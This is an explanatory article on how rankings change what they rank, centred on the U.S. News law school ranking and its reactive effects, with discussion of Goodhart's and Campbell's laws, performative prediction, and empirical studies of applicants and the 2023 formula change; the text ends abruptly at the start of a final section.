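# Reactivity of measures: how rankings change what they rank

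## What is reactivity, and how does it differ from Goodhart's and Campbell's laws?

Reactivity is people's tendency to change their behaviour because someone observes, evaluates or measures them. Psychologists have long known it as a nuisance in experiments. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used the idea to explain how American law schools changed after the magazine U.S. News and World Report began to rank them. They argued that students, employers and deans act on a public ranking, and that these actions alter the schools that the next ranking compares. They later expanded the argument into a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). The same problem can arise with any published score that people have reason to care about, including the benchmarks developers use to compare AI models.

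Reactivity overlaps with two older sayings, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, which both describe measures becoming less accurate when people are under pressure to score well on them. Reactivity is a wider idea, because people's reactions can also make a measure more accurate than it was at the start.

### The law school ranking

U.S. News published its first ranking of colleges in 1983 and its first ranking of law schools in 1987. It has ranked law schools every year since 1990. Earlier rankings of American universities were mostly for academic insiders, as Sauder and Espeland recount in *Rating the Rankings*, an article for the sociology magazine Contexts. U.S. News wrote for applicants and their families.

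In the version of the formula that Espeland and Sauder describe in 2007, a school's score has four components. Reputation, which comes from surveys, counts for 40%. Selectivity, which includes the median score of new students on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), counts for 25%. The placement of graduates in jobs counts for 20% and faculty resources for 15%. These components come in different units, so the magazine first standardises them: it takes a school's figure, subtracts the average for all schools and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the schools spread around that average. It then adds up the weighted results:

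$$S = 0.40\,R + 0.25\,A + 0.20\,P + 0.15\,F$$

Here *R*, *A*, *P* and *F* are the standardised figures for reputation, selectivity (admissions), placement and faculty resources. Finally, the magazine rescales the sums so that the top school scores 100.

Standardising makes every score relative, so a school rises only by gaining on the others. If all schools raised their LSAT medians by two points, each would be as far from the average as before and the ranking would not change. Sauder and Espeland point out in Contexts that a tenth of a point on one criterion can change a school's rank. They also call the weights arbitrary, since a different and equally defensible set would give a different order.

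Espeland and Sauder argue that two mechanisms induce reactivity. One, which they call commensuration, turns different qualities into quantities on one shared scale. The other is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which reactions to a measure confirm its predictions or make it more valid.

### From a flaw in experiments to a subject of study

The technical sense of "reactivity" goes back to a 1957 paper by the American psychologist Donald Campbell on the validity of experiments in social settings. Campbell called a measure reactive if it modifies what the researcher is trying to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a film reduces prejudice, and gives the audience a questionnaire on prejudice before the showing. The questions may alert people to the film's message, so that they watch it differently than they otherwise would. Any change in their answers afterwards could reflect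 the film itself or the effect of the first questionnaire, and the researcher cannot separate the two without another group that skips that questionnaire.

In this setting reactivity is a flaw because it threatens validity, which is how well a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure. Careful researchers design their studies to prevent it. However, according to an article in The Psychologist, psychologists usually assume that filling in a questionnaire doesn't change people's thoughts, feelings or behaviour, and the evidence against this assumption is increasingly strong. The evidence is compelling for emotional reactions among people who answer questions about an illness that matters to them personally.

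Philosophers of science have studied a closely related idea called reflexive prediction. The usual example is a bank run, in which a public warning that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure. *Reflexive Measurement* (2022) extends the idea from forecasts to measurements that causally affect what they measure, a concept close to Campbell's 1957 definition.

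Espeland and Sauder kept Campbell's concept but used it differently. They wanted to explain the ranking's effects on law schools, rather than remove those effects to measure the schools more accurately. This suits the case because there is no other set of American law schools unaffected by U.S. News to study, whereas a psychologist can discard a spoiled questionnaire and start again with new subjects. The responses of deans and applicants to the ranking have become part of the schools themselves.

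Their approach also brings out a tension in public measures generally. A description should leave its object unchanged, while an incentive is meant to change it. Supporters of the U.S. News ranking want it to do both. Sauder and Espeland report in Contexts that supporters say the ranking gives families comparative information they could not otherwise get, and makes schools accountable by showing them where they need to improve. The first benefit depends on figures that mean the same thing from year to year, and the second on schools working to change those figures. The two are compatible only if schools raise their numbers by improving what the numbers are supposed to reflect, which the formula does not require.

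### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and Strathern's wording

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they looked for something more manageable that moved with it. Many chose a monetary aggregate, one of several measures of the money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

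Goodhart made the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year, and it identifies "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the one that first mentions the law. The paper discusses the system of monetary control that Britain adopted in 1971. In the reprint, Goodhart (1984) calls Britain's experience with that system "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

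One cause of the collapse is substitution. McIntyre (2000), drawing on an old reference book, explains that if the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, financial institutions can easily devise new assets that fall outside the definition. The restricted total then no longer tracks spending as it used to. Goodhart adds a second cause, which is that authorities want to be seen to meet the targets they have announced, so they may ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

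According to *Goodhart's law*, the law was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The Lucas critique, by contrast, is a worked-out argument in economics. Both share the core idea that when policymakers change how they control people, people change their behaviour, and relationships estimated from the old behaviour stop holding. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes a later interview, for the book *Tickbox*, in which Goodhart said that the line had become better known than perhaps hundreds of more serious academic articles.

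Campbell's law comes from the same Donald Campbell, nearly twenty years after the paper on reactive measures, when he was working on programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes achieve anything. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he complained that most economists treated the available figures as though they were perfect, and thought psychologists were better prepared to ask what a number measures. According to the law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the social process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell used school testing as an example. Test scores may indicate achievement well while teachers aim at general competence, but once the scores become the goal of teaching, they no longer indicate achievement well and the teaching gets worse.

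It is hard to tell from these dates which law came first. Campbell had presented a version of the 1976 paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney meeting. Goodhart was writing about a correlation that policymakers hoped to exploit, whereas Campbell was writing about an indicator that officials used to judge a programme.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the spread of audit in British universities. In it, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had applied Goodhart's law to the study of accountability the year before. The new wording is easier to remember and much broader. Goodhart had written only that a "statistical regularity", a relationship between two quantities,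 would *tend* to collapse. The blog essay *goodhart as epistemologist* notes the change from "regularity" to "measure" and objects to the popular lesson that targets always mislead, which Goodhart never drew. If the link between deposits and inflation breaks down, a central bank's count of deposits can still be accurate, but it becomes a bad guide to policy.

Espeland and Sauder's 2007 article quotes Strathern's sentence and cites Campbell's 1957 paper, but its references include neither Goodhart nor Campbell's 1976 paper. The main term in the theory of reactivity therefore comes from the study of experiments, and the theory's only link to the two laws is through Strathern.

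### Two directions in which validity can move

To see the difference, suppose a law school admits five students with LSAT scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170. The median, or middle score, is 160. If the ranking counts only full-time students, the school can raise its median to 165 by moving the two students with the lowest scores into a part-time programme, which leaves only 160, 165 and 170 to be counted. The school still has the same five students, and none of them is better prepared.

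This is gaming, which means improving a measured number without improving the quality it is meant to reflect. Both laws describe it well. As Goodhart would expect, the published median no longer tracks the strength of the whole intake the way it did before. The pressure has also distorted the process, as Campbell would expect, since two students are now on a part-time course for the sake of the median.

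The following year, the school's reported median of 165 raises its rank, and applicants who take the rank as a sign of quality begin to prefer the school. The next class has scores of 155, 160, 165, 170 and 175, so the school can put all five students in the full-time programme and still report a median of 165. The figure is now accurate because people believed it the year before, when it misdescribed the class.

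Validity has gone up in this example, which neither law predicts, though the rise does not refute them either. Goodhart's law applies when someone puts pressure on a regularity to control something, and the applicants here are only choosing a school. Campbell's law comes closer because its second half concerns changes in the world as well as in the figures. But Campbell describes those changes as corruption, and a stronger class is not obviously corrupt. Reactivity covers both the gaming and the stronger class because its definition requires only that people respond to the measure. Their response can make the number a better or worse measure, and the same ranking can have both effects at once in different schools, or in one school in successive years.

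The median is more valid only in that it now matches the LSAT scores of the people in the classroom. It is no better evidence than before of how well the school teaches them.

### Performative stability

Machine learning researchers have described the second direction mathematically. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict, as predictions that support decisions often do. Developers usually notice only that their data have drifted away from the model, so they retrain it on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues asked where repeated retraining ends.

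Write θ for a prediction rule and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once the rule is in use and people have responded to it. Write ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss, the size of the rule's error on a single case *z*. A rule θ\* is performatively stable if

$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The rule θ\* is stable if, of all the available rules, it has the lowest average error on the data collected after θ\* is put into use and people react to it. Retraining on those data then gives no reason to change the rule.

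That does not make it the best rule to use. The search holds the data fixed at *D*(θ\*), although a different rule would have produced different data. To find the most accurate rule overall, one has to let the data change with the rule and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Researchers call this quantity the performative risk, and a rule that minimises it is performatively optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) compares the two definitions to examine whether predictors that match the outcomes they shape are worth having. Even in simple settings, a predictor can meet one definition but not the other. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a predictor fitted to the world as it would be if nobody used it. Under certain assumptions, retraining leaves that predictor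 unchanged, but it does not minimise performative risk.

Suppose a magazine can publish one of two rankings of schools, "A first" or "B first", and counts an error whenever the school it placed second turns out to have better bar exam results. Strong applicants favor the school ranked first, but they do so more readily when that school is A, because it is in a livelier city.

| Ranking in use | A has better results | B has better results | Error of "A first" | Error of "B first" |
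|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A first" | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| "B first" | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Both rankings are stable. If a magazine publishes "B first" and checks its record, it will find that it was wrong 40% of the time and that "A first" would have been wrong in 60% of the same cases, so it will see no reason to change. It never sees the upper row, where publishing "A first" is wrong only 20% of the time. The lower error rate doesn't show that A is the better school, because the two could have identical teaching, with the whole gap in results coming from students who enrolled because of the ranking.

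Repeated retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved necessary and sufficient conditions for it to converge to a stable point with nearly minimal loss. Roughly, the loss function must be well behaved and the data must not respond too sharply to changes in the rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) achieves stability without these conditions by using learning algorithms with low regret, which is the gap between an algorithm's total error and that of the best single rule in hindsight.

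This framework applies only loosely to the U.S. News ranking. Its editors choose the weights by judgement and do not fit them to any later outcome, so there is no loss to minimise. It is also unclear which outcome they would use, because educational quality has many viable and competing definitions, as Sauder and Espeland observe in Contexts. Until people agree on one, nobody can calculate whether the formula is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

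## How did the U.S. News ranking change law schools?

For their 2007 article, Espeland and Sauder asked people who worked in law schools how they responded to the U.S. News ranking and why. They held 136 open-ended interviews in two waves, 66 for breadth and 70 for depth, covering 70 of the roughly 190 accredited schools. Espeland and Sauder also visited seven schools to see how different offices dealt with the ranking.

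Interviews like these are good evidence of how changes happen. An admissions director can explain why a school moved some students to a part-time course, which nobody could learn from the published median. Some interviewees had also worked in law schools before the annual rankings began and could describe the difference. But the interviews can't show how common a practice was, or how much of a change would have happened without U.S. News. The schools also chose whether to take part. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland recalls that people at some schools praised the research and then refused to let the two sociologists study them.

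The 2016 book draws on more than 200 interviews and gives much more space to applicants and career advisers. In *Review of Engines of anxiety*, the law professor VanZandt (2017) objects that only 33 of the interviewees were faculty members, and that the sociologists interviewed people from first-tier schools twice as often as people from fourth-tier ones. VanZandt also finds little in the book about whether the ranking affects what students learn. This is a large gap, because a school could reorganise itself around the ranking and still teach just as well as before.

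### How reactions make a ranking come true

Espeland and Sauder describe four ways a ranking can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the most direct one, applicants and donors act on differences too small to mean anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two schools have overall scores of 60.2 and 60.0. Before the magazine publishes the scores, applicants admitted to both schools split evenly between them. Afterwards, 60% choose the higher-scoring school. Its median LSAT score rises by a point and its rival's falls by a point. If each LSAT point is worth half a point in the overall score, the schools now have 60.7 and 59.5, and the gap has grown from 0.2 to 1.2.

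The original gap between the two schools might have come from a handful of survey answers. A year later their students do differ, and anyone who looks back will think the first ranking reflected a real difference. The gap won't necessarily keep growing, because the school that gained may start to lose its best applicants to schools ranked above it.

The ranking also affects law schools through its reputation surveys, the largest part of the score. According to *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* (Espeland, 2016), the magazine sent the academic survey to four people at each school: the dean, the academic dean, the head of the appointments committee and the most recently tenured professor. None of them can know all the other schools well. People who know little about a school tend to fall back on its past rank, so last year's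 result is counted as a fresh opinion in this year's score.

Universities also allocate money by rank. A law school that rose might get a larger budget from its university, which helped it keep its new rank because the formula counted spending per student.

The ranking changes schools most slowly through imitation. VanZandt notes that the formula favours the model of an elite research school and penalises schools with a different mission. Espeland and Sauder, in *Engines of Anxiety*, found that competition for rank made law schools more alike and less accessible to non-traditional students. As schools give up aims that the formula ignores, the formula becomes more valid in the odd sense that it leaves out less of what they aim to do.

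Some deans defended the list on the ground that it only recorded an order that lawyers already knew. This defence has some merit. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007), a report for the organisation that runs the LSAT, describes how U.S. News made its first law school list in 1987. It polled 183 deans, got 96 replies and listed the 20 schools that appeared most often in the deans' top tens. The top of the list was also very stable, with first place not changing hands for decades until April 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *Access Lex Offers a New Ranking System Focused on Law Schools Contributions* (2026). However, a self-fulfilling ranking would also be stable at the top, so this stability doesn't show that the deans were right. Their defence is much weaker for lower-ranked schools, because it is hard to believe that lawyers agreed on which school was 36th and which was 38th.

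### What happens when schools become numbers

Applicants can react to a gap of 0.2 only because the ranking puts the schools on one scale, a process called commensuration. Espeland and Sauder illustrate it by comparing Yale with the University of New Mexico. Yale is a rich private school that produces many law professors and judges. New Mexico is a public school known for American Indian law and for its clinical teaching, in which students work on real cases. Someone choosing between them on those grounds has to decide what kind of lawyer to become. In the ranking, the two schools differ only in how high they score on the same scale.

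Putting schools on a common scale makes them easy to compare because it discards information. Students told Espeland and Sauder that teaching quality, access to teachers, diversity, class size, alumni networks and tuition were among the most important influences on their choice of school. The U.S. News formula included none of these, as Academe's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education* points out.

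It also puts every school in a precise relation to every other. From 1992 U.S. News ranked every accredited law school, though for much of that time it grouped the lower ones into tiers. In other professional fields it ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools. New Mexico's position therefore depends on what dozens of other law schools do, including some that its staff may never have regarded as rivals. Espeland observes that a dean can also use the components of the score to make comparisons within a school, between the admissions office and the careers office, although the two do quite different jobs.

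Finally, such bare numbers prompt people to question what they represent. The formula counted the volumes in a school's library, for example, and Espeland asks whether spending money on library books improves the education. Taking the score apart to criticise it also taught administrators which parts they could change. At almost all the schools, staff worked backwards from the rank to its components, picked the ones they could most easily control and set targets for them. Espeland calls this reverse engineering, as did many administrators.

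### Money, jobs and gaming

Administrators most consistently told Sauder and Espeland that the ranking had shifted money to merit scholarships and marketing. A merit scholarship can attract a student with a high LSAT score who would otherwise go elsewhere. Under the old formula, it could also improve the school's rank directly, because the magazine gave schools some credit for spending on financial aid. The marketing was aimed at people who fill in the reputation surveys. A law professor who reviewed the book for Academe was receiving the year's brochures from other law schools as he or she read it, and one announced that an institute had "shot up six spots" in its specialist ranking. Many administrators doubted that this spending was productive, but they did it anyway.

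The ranking also changed some jobs at law schools. Careers staff used to spend their time advising students and keeping up contacts with employers. Because the formula counted the share of graduates in work, they now spend much of that time tracking down former students to ask whether they have a job. Admissions officers worked to a target median score, which made it harder to accept applicants with low scores but other strengths. These employees could also lose their jobs over very small drops in rank. The careers director of a first-tier school told Espeland and Sauder that the dean had fired her the week before because the school had fallen from 36th to 38th.

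Gaming sometimes meant giving false figures. In 1995, 29 of 177 schools reported a higher LSAT median to U.S. News than they did to their accreditor, the American Bar Association. But most of the methods that Espeland and Sauder describe needed no false figures:

- Schools moved students with low scores into part-time programmes.
- They admitted students as transfers in the second year, when their grades and test scores no longer counted.
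- They encouraged applications from people they expected to reject, which made them look more selective.
- They timed professors' leave so that more of them were present when the magazine counted staff.

Gaming can spread to schools that dislike it, as it did with employment figures. In Good Authority's *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), the two sociologists explain that schools had usually counted graduates as employed only if they had jobs in law. Then some schools noticed that neither the magazine nor the Bar Association had defined "employed". They began counting graduates who drove taxis or worked in fast food, and their figures rose dramatically. Because the score is relative, schools that kept the stricter definition fell, and many of them switched to the looser one even though they thought it made the figure less useful. Soon schools that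 were not highly ranked were reporting employment close to 100%, even when jobs were scarce.

After the 2008 recession, graduates with large debts and no legal work sued some law schools for false advertising, and members of Congress threatened to regulate the schools' employment figures. The Bar Association and U.S. News then began to require more detail, such as whether a job was part-time and whether it needed a law degree. Schools now publish more information than they used to, which benefits applicants, but it is less clear that the ranking deserves the credit. The ranking created the pressure to inflate the figures, and much of the pressure to correct them came from lawsuits and politicians. U.S. News, however, stopped publishing the weights of all the smaller components of its ranking, to make gaming harder.

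Espeland argues that schools manipulated the numbers instead of trying to improve partly because improvement takes too long. A school may need many years to earn a better reputation, but the ranking comes out every year, and a dean can lose their job before slow improvements show. Espeland also argues that people are more willing to manipulate a measure they already think is meaningless. She expects less gaming where staff regard a measure as legitimate, have time to carry out new policies and get some reward for effort as well as results. This generalisation from the interviews is plausible, but the law school case can't test it because the conditions for gaming were all present at once.

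### Why schools could not ignore the ranking

Organisations often respond to unwelcome demands by complying on paper while their staff carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools had not managed to do this with the U.S. News ranking. They drew their answer from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that people who are constantly watched and compared with a norm begin to police themselves. On this account, law schools responded partly because of outside pressure and partly because administrators feared falling in the ranking and were tempted by the chance to rise. Even those who fought the ranking gave it still more attention, because they had to study it closely.

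Deans told Espeland and Sauder that applicants, employers and trustees all used the ranking, so it had consequences whether or not it was accurate. When some schools refused to supply data, U.S. News estimated the missing figures, which was likely to lower those schools' ranks. VanZandt agrees with Espeland and Sauder that a boycott was therefore a "hollow choice". Espeland explains in the interview with Ossandón and colleagues that resistance failed because deans do not decide where people apply. Applicants have little power individually, but their combined choices change a school's figures.

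A school that refuses on its own to cooperate with the ranking falls behind the others, which would not happen if all schools refused together. Dental schools had done this successfully, and the sociologists held them up as a model, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*. Law schools did not try anything comparable until 2022.

Business schools are a useful comparison because several publications rank them. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 30 business school administrators and heard about many of the same effects, including gaming. But the deans said that small changes in rank did less damage because the rankings disagreed and a school could cite the one that suited it. This suggests that U.S. News influenced law schools so strongly partly because it had no serious competitor. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from the deans' impressions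 and business schools differ from law schools in other ways.

Deans in the early interviews remembered life before the ranking and resented the change. In 2021 Sauder wondered whether their successors felt the same conflict. Hiring committees now ask candidates for deanships how they would deal with the ranking or the school's reputation, so anyone who takes the job has already accepted that dealing with these is part of it.

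### Applicants and value capture

The ranking also affected how applicants thought of themselves. Espeland and Sauder found that many treated a school's rank as a measure of their own abilities and saw rejection by a first-tier school as a personal failure. Applicants online called the schools near the bottom "TTT", for "third tier toilet".

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has built on this material a more general idea called value capture, the subject of his book *The Score* (2026). Value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets the simplified version take over. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen gives himself as an example. He went into philosophy because he loved its big questions, became obsessed with journal rankings and ended up writing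 philosophy that bored him.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, uses *Engines of Anxiety* as the main case study. He takes from it the claim that choosing a law school once made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career, and that the ranking replaced much of this thinking with the aim of getting into the "best" school. He adds his own argument that this is harmful because an institution's measures have to be easy to collect and compare on a large scale, so people who adopt them as values give up the chance to fit their values to their own lives.

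Nguyen does not count every use of a ranking as value capture. Someone who wants to work for immigration reform may want a highly ranked school for the influence it brings, and may still turn down the highest-ranked offer for a school that teaches activism better. That applicant uses rank to serve a goal they chose. The distinction is hard to apply to real applicants because top law firms screen candidates by the rank of their school, so caring a great deal about rank can be sensible. Nguyen relies on Espeland and Sauder's report that most students seemed to care about rank directly. But an applicant who says "I want the best school I can get into" could be captured or merely prudent, and we could tell which only if they had to choose between rank and something else they wanted.

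He also simplifies the history a little when he writes that there were no law school rankings before U.S. News. Sauder and Espeland mention one from the early 1970s, which covered only the top nine schools.

The more important difference is over whether the ranking changed the values of the people who run the schools. Nguyen suggests that they may only have been responding to bad incentives, while *The Discipline of Rankings* describes administrators who had absorbed the ranking's standards. If the ranking lost its influence over applicants and budgets, deans who had only followed incentives should return to their old priorities, but deans who had come to judge their own work by rank would probably keep chasing it.

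## How well has the effect been measured, and what happened when the formula changed?

Deans told Espeland and Sauder that they had to care about rank because applicants did. In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster (2006) tested whether applicants did, using admissions data from 1996 to 2003. They used a fixed-effects regression, which compares each school with itself in other years and so removes the influence of anything about the school that stays the same, such as its location. Simply comparing schools with one another would not isolate the effect of rank, because famous schools would attract more applicants even without a ranking.

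Within the top 50, a school that rose one place received about 19 more applications. The share of its applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more rose by 0.13 percentage points. Its yield, the share of admitted applicants who enrol, rose by 0.18 points, so a school that made 1,000 offers would gain about two students. These effects are small, but about 68% of the top 50 changed places each year, usually because of score differences too small to be meaningful.

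Sauder and Lancaster also looked for the feedback that would make a ranking self-fulfilling. They found that when a school's share of high-scoring applicants rose by one percentage point, its later rank improved by about half a place. Together, the two estimates imply that a school that rises ten places by luck increases its share of high scorers by 1.3 points, which later improves its rank by about 0.6 of a place. Feedback this weak can't produce the "vicious cycle" that one administrator described to them, at least not through applications alone. The evidence for this feedback is also weaker than the evidence on applications, because this regression left out the fixed effects.

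Even with fixed effects, something else may change at the same time as the rank. A large gift to a school, for example, could improve its reputation and attract applicants directly. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, addressed this problem for undergraduate colleges by using changes in how U.S. News displayed its results. When the magazine printed ranks, a college that rose one place received about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, their ranks had no effect on applications, even though readers had the quality data and an explanation of the method. This is good evidence that applicants respond to the printed rank and not only to the facts behind it. However, sending an extra application is a much easier decision than choosing where to enrol, and the result may not apply to law schools.

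### Do reputations follow past ranks?

The interviews suggested that people who fill in the reputation surveys rely on a school's past rank. The law professor Richard Schmalbeck had tested this in 1998 and found that schools that fell in the ranking did not get lower reputation scores in the next year's survey.

Stake (2006), in *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation*, used a larger set of schools and found what he called an echo, in which a school's overall rank influences its later reputation scores. Suppose that academics place a school 10th for reputation but U.S. News places it 20th overall. Stake's estimates imply that, before 1997, the school's reputation would slip about one place towards 20th in the following year. In later years it would slip by only about a quarter of a place, too little to distinguish from no effect. Stake had expected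 the echo to fade as reputations moved closer to the ranks, but among lawyers it grew stronger, perhaps because students who had used the ranking to choose a school were now answering the survey.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Schmalbeck had limited data and could easily have missed a drift of one place for every ten.

Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, repeated the test with data from 1994 to 2013 and a method better suited to figures that change slowly. They found an echo among both academics and lawyers, mainly for schools that had never been in the top 40. Applicants responded too. A rise of 17 points (one standard deviation) in a school's overall score raised its median LSAT by about one point the next year and about 2.5 points over five years. But they found no sign that employers responded, either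 in the salaries they paid or the share of graduates they hired.

The effect can grow because last year's reputation or LSAT median carries over into this year's. Stake and Alexeev describe this with the equation

$$y_t = \alpha\,y_{t-1} + \beta\,x_{t-1}$$

Here *y* is the outcome, such as a school's reputation, and *x* is its overall score. β is the effect of the score in the first year, and α is the share of the previous year's outcome that carries over. For academic reputation, α is about 0.64. If a school keeps its higher score, the effect after five years is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + 0.64³ + 0.64⁴, or about 2.5 times the first-year effect. Stake and Alexeev present their five-year figures as the result of a change in a single year, but their equation gives those figures only if the change lasts. If the score rises for only one year, about a sixth of the first-year effect remains in the fifth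 year.

### Frye and Ryan's contrary result

The strongest evidence against all this comes from two law professors, Frye and Ryan (2025), who argue in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* that applicants have largely stopped caring about changes in rank. They built a "revealed preferences" ranking, which orders schools by the students they enrol. For each year from 2014 to 2023, they took the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of new students' LSAT scores and undergraduate grades, standardised the six figures and weighted them equally. They then compared each school's change in U.S. News rank with its change in this second ranking a year later. If applicants follow U.S. News, a school that rises should enrol a stronger class the next year, and the correlation should be clearly positive.

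| Change in U.S. News rank | Change in revealed preferences rank | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 2015–16 | −0.12 |
| 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 0.06 |
| 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 0.06 |
| 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 0.04 |
| 2018–19 | 2019–20 | −0.06 |
| 2019–20 | 2020–21 | −0.05 |
| 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 0.09 |
| 2021–22 | 2022–23 | −0.15 |

Half of the eight correlations are negative and none is far from zero. Frye and Ryan conclude that the ranking had been largely irrelevant to applicants for a decade and had recently become entirely irrelevant. They also write that the negative relationship has been getting stronger. Their figures don't support this, since the second-to-last correlation is the highest. With about 180 schools, chance alone would often produce correlations of this size.

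Frye and Ryan's result shows that a dean can predict almost nothing about the next class from a one-year change in rank, but it doesn't show that applicants ignore rank. Stake and Alexeev estimate that a school that rises ten places gains only about a quarter of an LSAT point the next year, and most schools move far fewer than ten places. An effect this small would be easily hidden by the other reasons one year's class differs from the last. Frye and Ryan acknowledge that the effect may take longer than a year to appear. They also had to estimate ranks for schools that U.S. News had left unnumbered, which adds some error.

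Scholarships could also hide the effect. The legal writer David Lat raised this with Frye and Ryan in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants* (2024). Almost 80% of law students get some discount on tuition, and lower-ranked schools often offer larger ones. If a school falls five places and spends more on scholarships to attract the same students, their LSAT scores and grades won't change. Frye and Ryan's method would find no response, even though the fall cost the school a lot of money. The two professors agreed that cost matters to students but said it is hard to track because schools are secretive about their prices. Stake and Alexeev cite a study of undergraduate colleges which found that grants and aid increased as rank worsened.

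Applicants may also care more about a school's general standing than its latest change in rank. Frye and Ryan's earlier ranking, based on where students enrolled, was broadly similar to that of U.S. News, although some religious and ideological schools ranked much higher in theirs. The lists may be similar because applicants follow the U.S. News ranking, or because both reflect an older order of prestige. Another study, described in Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022), covered all law school applications from 1989 to 2017 and found that students cared about rank at the very top, among Harvard, Stanford and Yale, but much less below that.

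Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame who studies the rankings, still thinks they matter. In Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), he says students consider rank even though more of them now focus on cost and jobs. He values the ranking for the broad groups it reveals, which generally match common opinion and employment results. This is an expert's judgement, not a test, but it fits the evidence better than the view that rankings are completely irrelevant. Rank may well have become less influential since Sauder and Lancaster's data ended in 2003, because applicants can now find much more information elsewhere.

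### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Yale announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News, and Harvard did the same. More than 60 schools eventually joined them. Of the top 14 schools, only Chicago and Cornell planned to keep providing data, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*. The deans made familiar complaints about the reputation surveys and the pressure to spend aid on high scorers. Yale also objected that the magazine effectively treated graduates on school-funded fellowships as unemployed.

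U.S. News responded to the boycott in January 2023 with a new formula. It also said it would rank schools whether or not they cooperated, using data that the schools already had to give the American Bar Association. The boycott had therefore helped to change the ranking, and Yale continued it even though it could no longer deprive the magazine of the data it needed.

TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* lists the old and new weights. The edition labelled 2023 came out in spring 2022, and the one labelled 2024 came out in spring 2023.

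| Component | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | **26%** | **58%** |
| Jobs ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Bar passage | 3% | 25% |
| Jobs at graduation and student debt | 9% | 0% |
| **Reputation** | **40%** | **25%** |
| **Selectivity** | **21%** | **10%** |
| Median LSAT | 11.25% | 5% |
| Other selectivity measures | 9.75% | 5% |
| **Resources** | **13%** | **7%** |
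| Spending per student | 9% | 0% |
| Other resources | 4% | 7% |

U.S. News dropped spending per student from the formula even though the deans had not complained about it. Muller pointed out at the time, in *Who's likely to benefit from the new USNWR law school rankings formula?* (Excess of Democracy), that U.S. News could not collect this figure without the schools' help. The schools' withholding of data probably contributed more to this change than the deans' arguments did.

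The new formula reordered schools that had hardly changed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The US News T14 Is Dead* shows that the same 14 schools filled the top 14 places from 1990 to 2022, with three small exceptions. That group has broken up under the new formula. Texas A&M rose from 46th to 29th in 2023 and reached 22nd by 2025. It had been improving before the change, but the new weights must explain much of its 17-place jump in one year.

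Frye and Ryan suspect that U.S. News made its ranking more volatile to keep law schools interested in it. The magazine's next decision, to average employment and bar results over two years starting in 2024, does not fit this theory well, because it reduced movement in the ranking. Muller, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Muller*, had projected that Cornell would fall to 18th, but it fell only to 14th. Muller said the magazine might have made the change to avoid results like the projected one, but admitted there was no proof.

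### Did schools follow the new weights?

The formula change is a kind of natural experiment, because U.S. News altered the rewards for all schools at once. If schools work on whatever the formula counts, they should have put less effort into LSAT medians after 2023 and more into jobs and bar passage. One would expect more school-funded jobs, more bar exam preparation and less merit aid for applicants with high LSAT scores.

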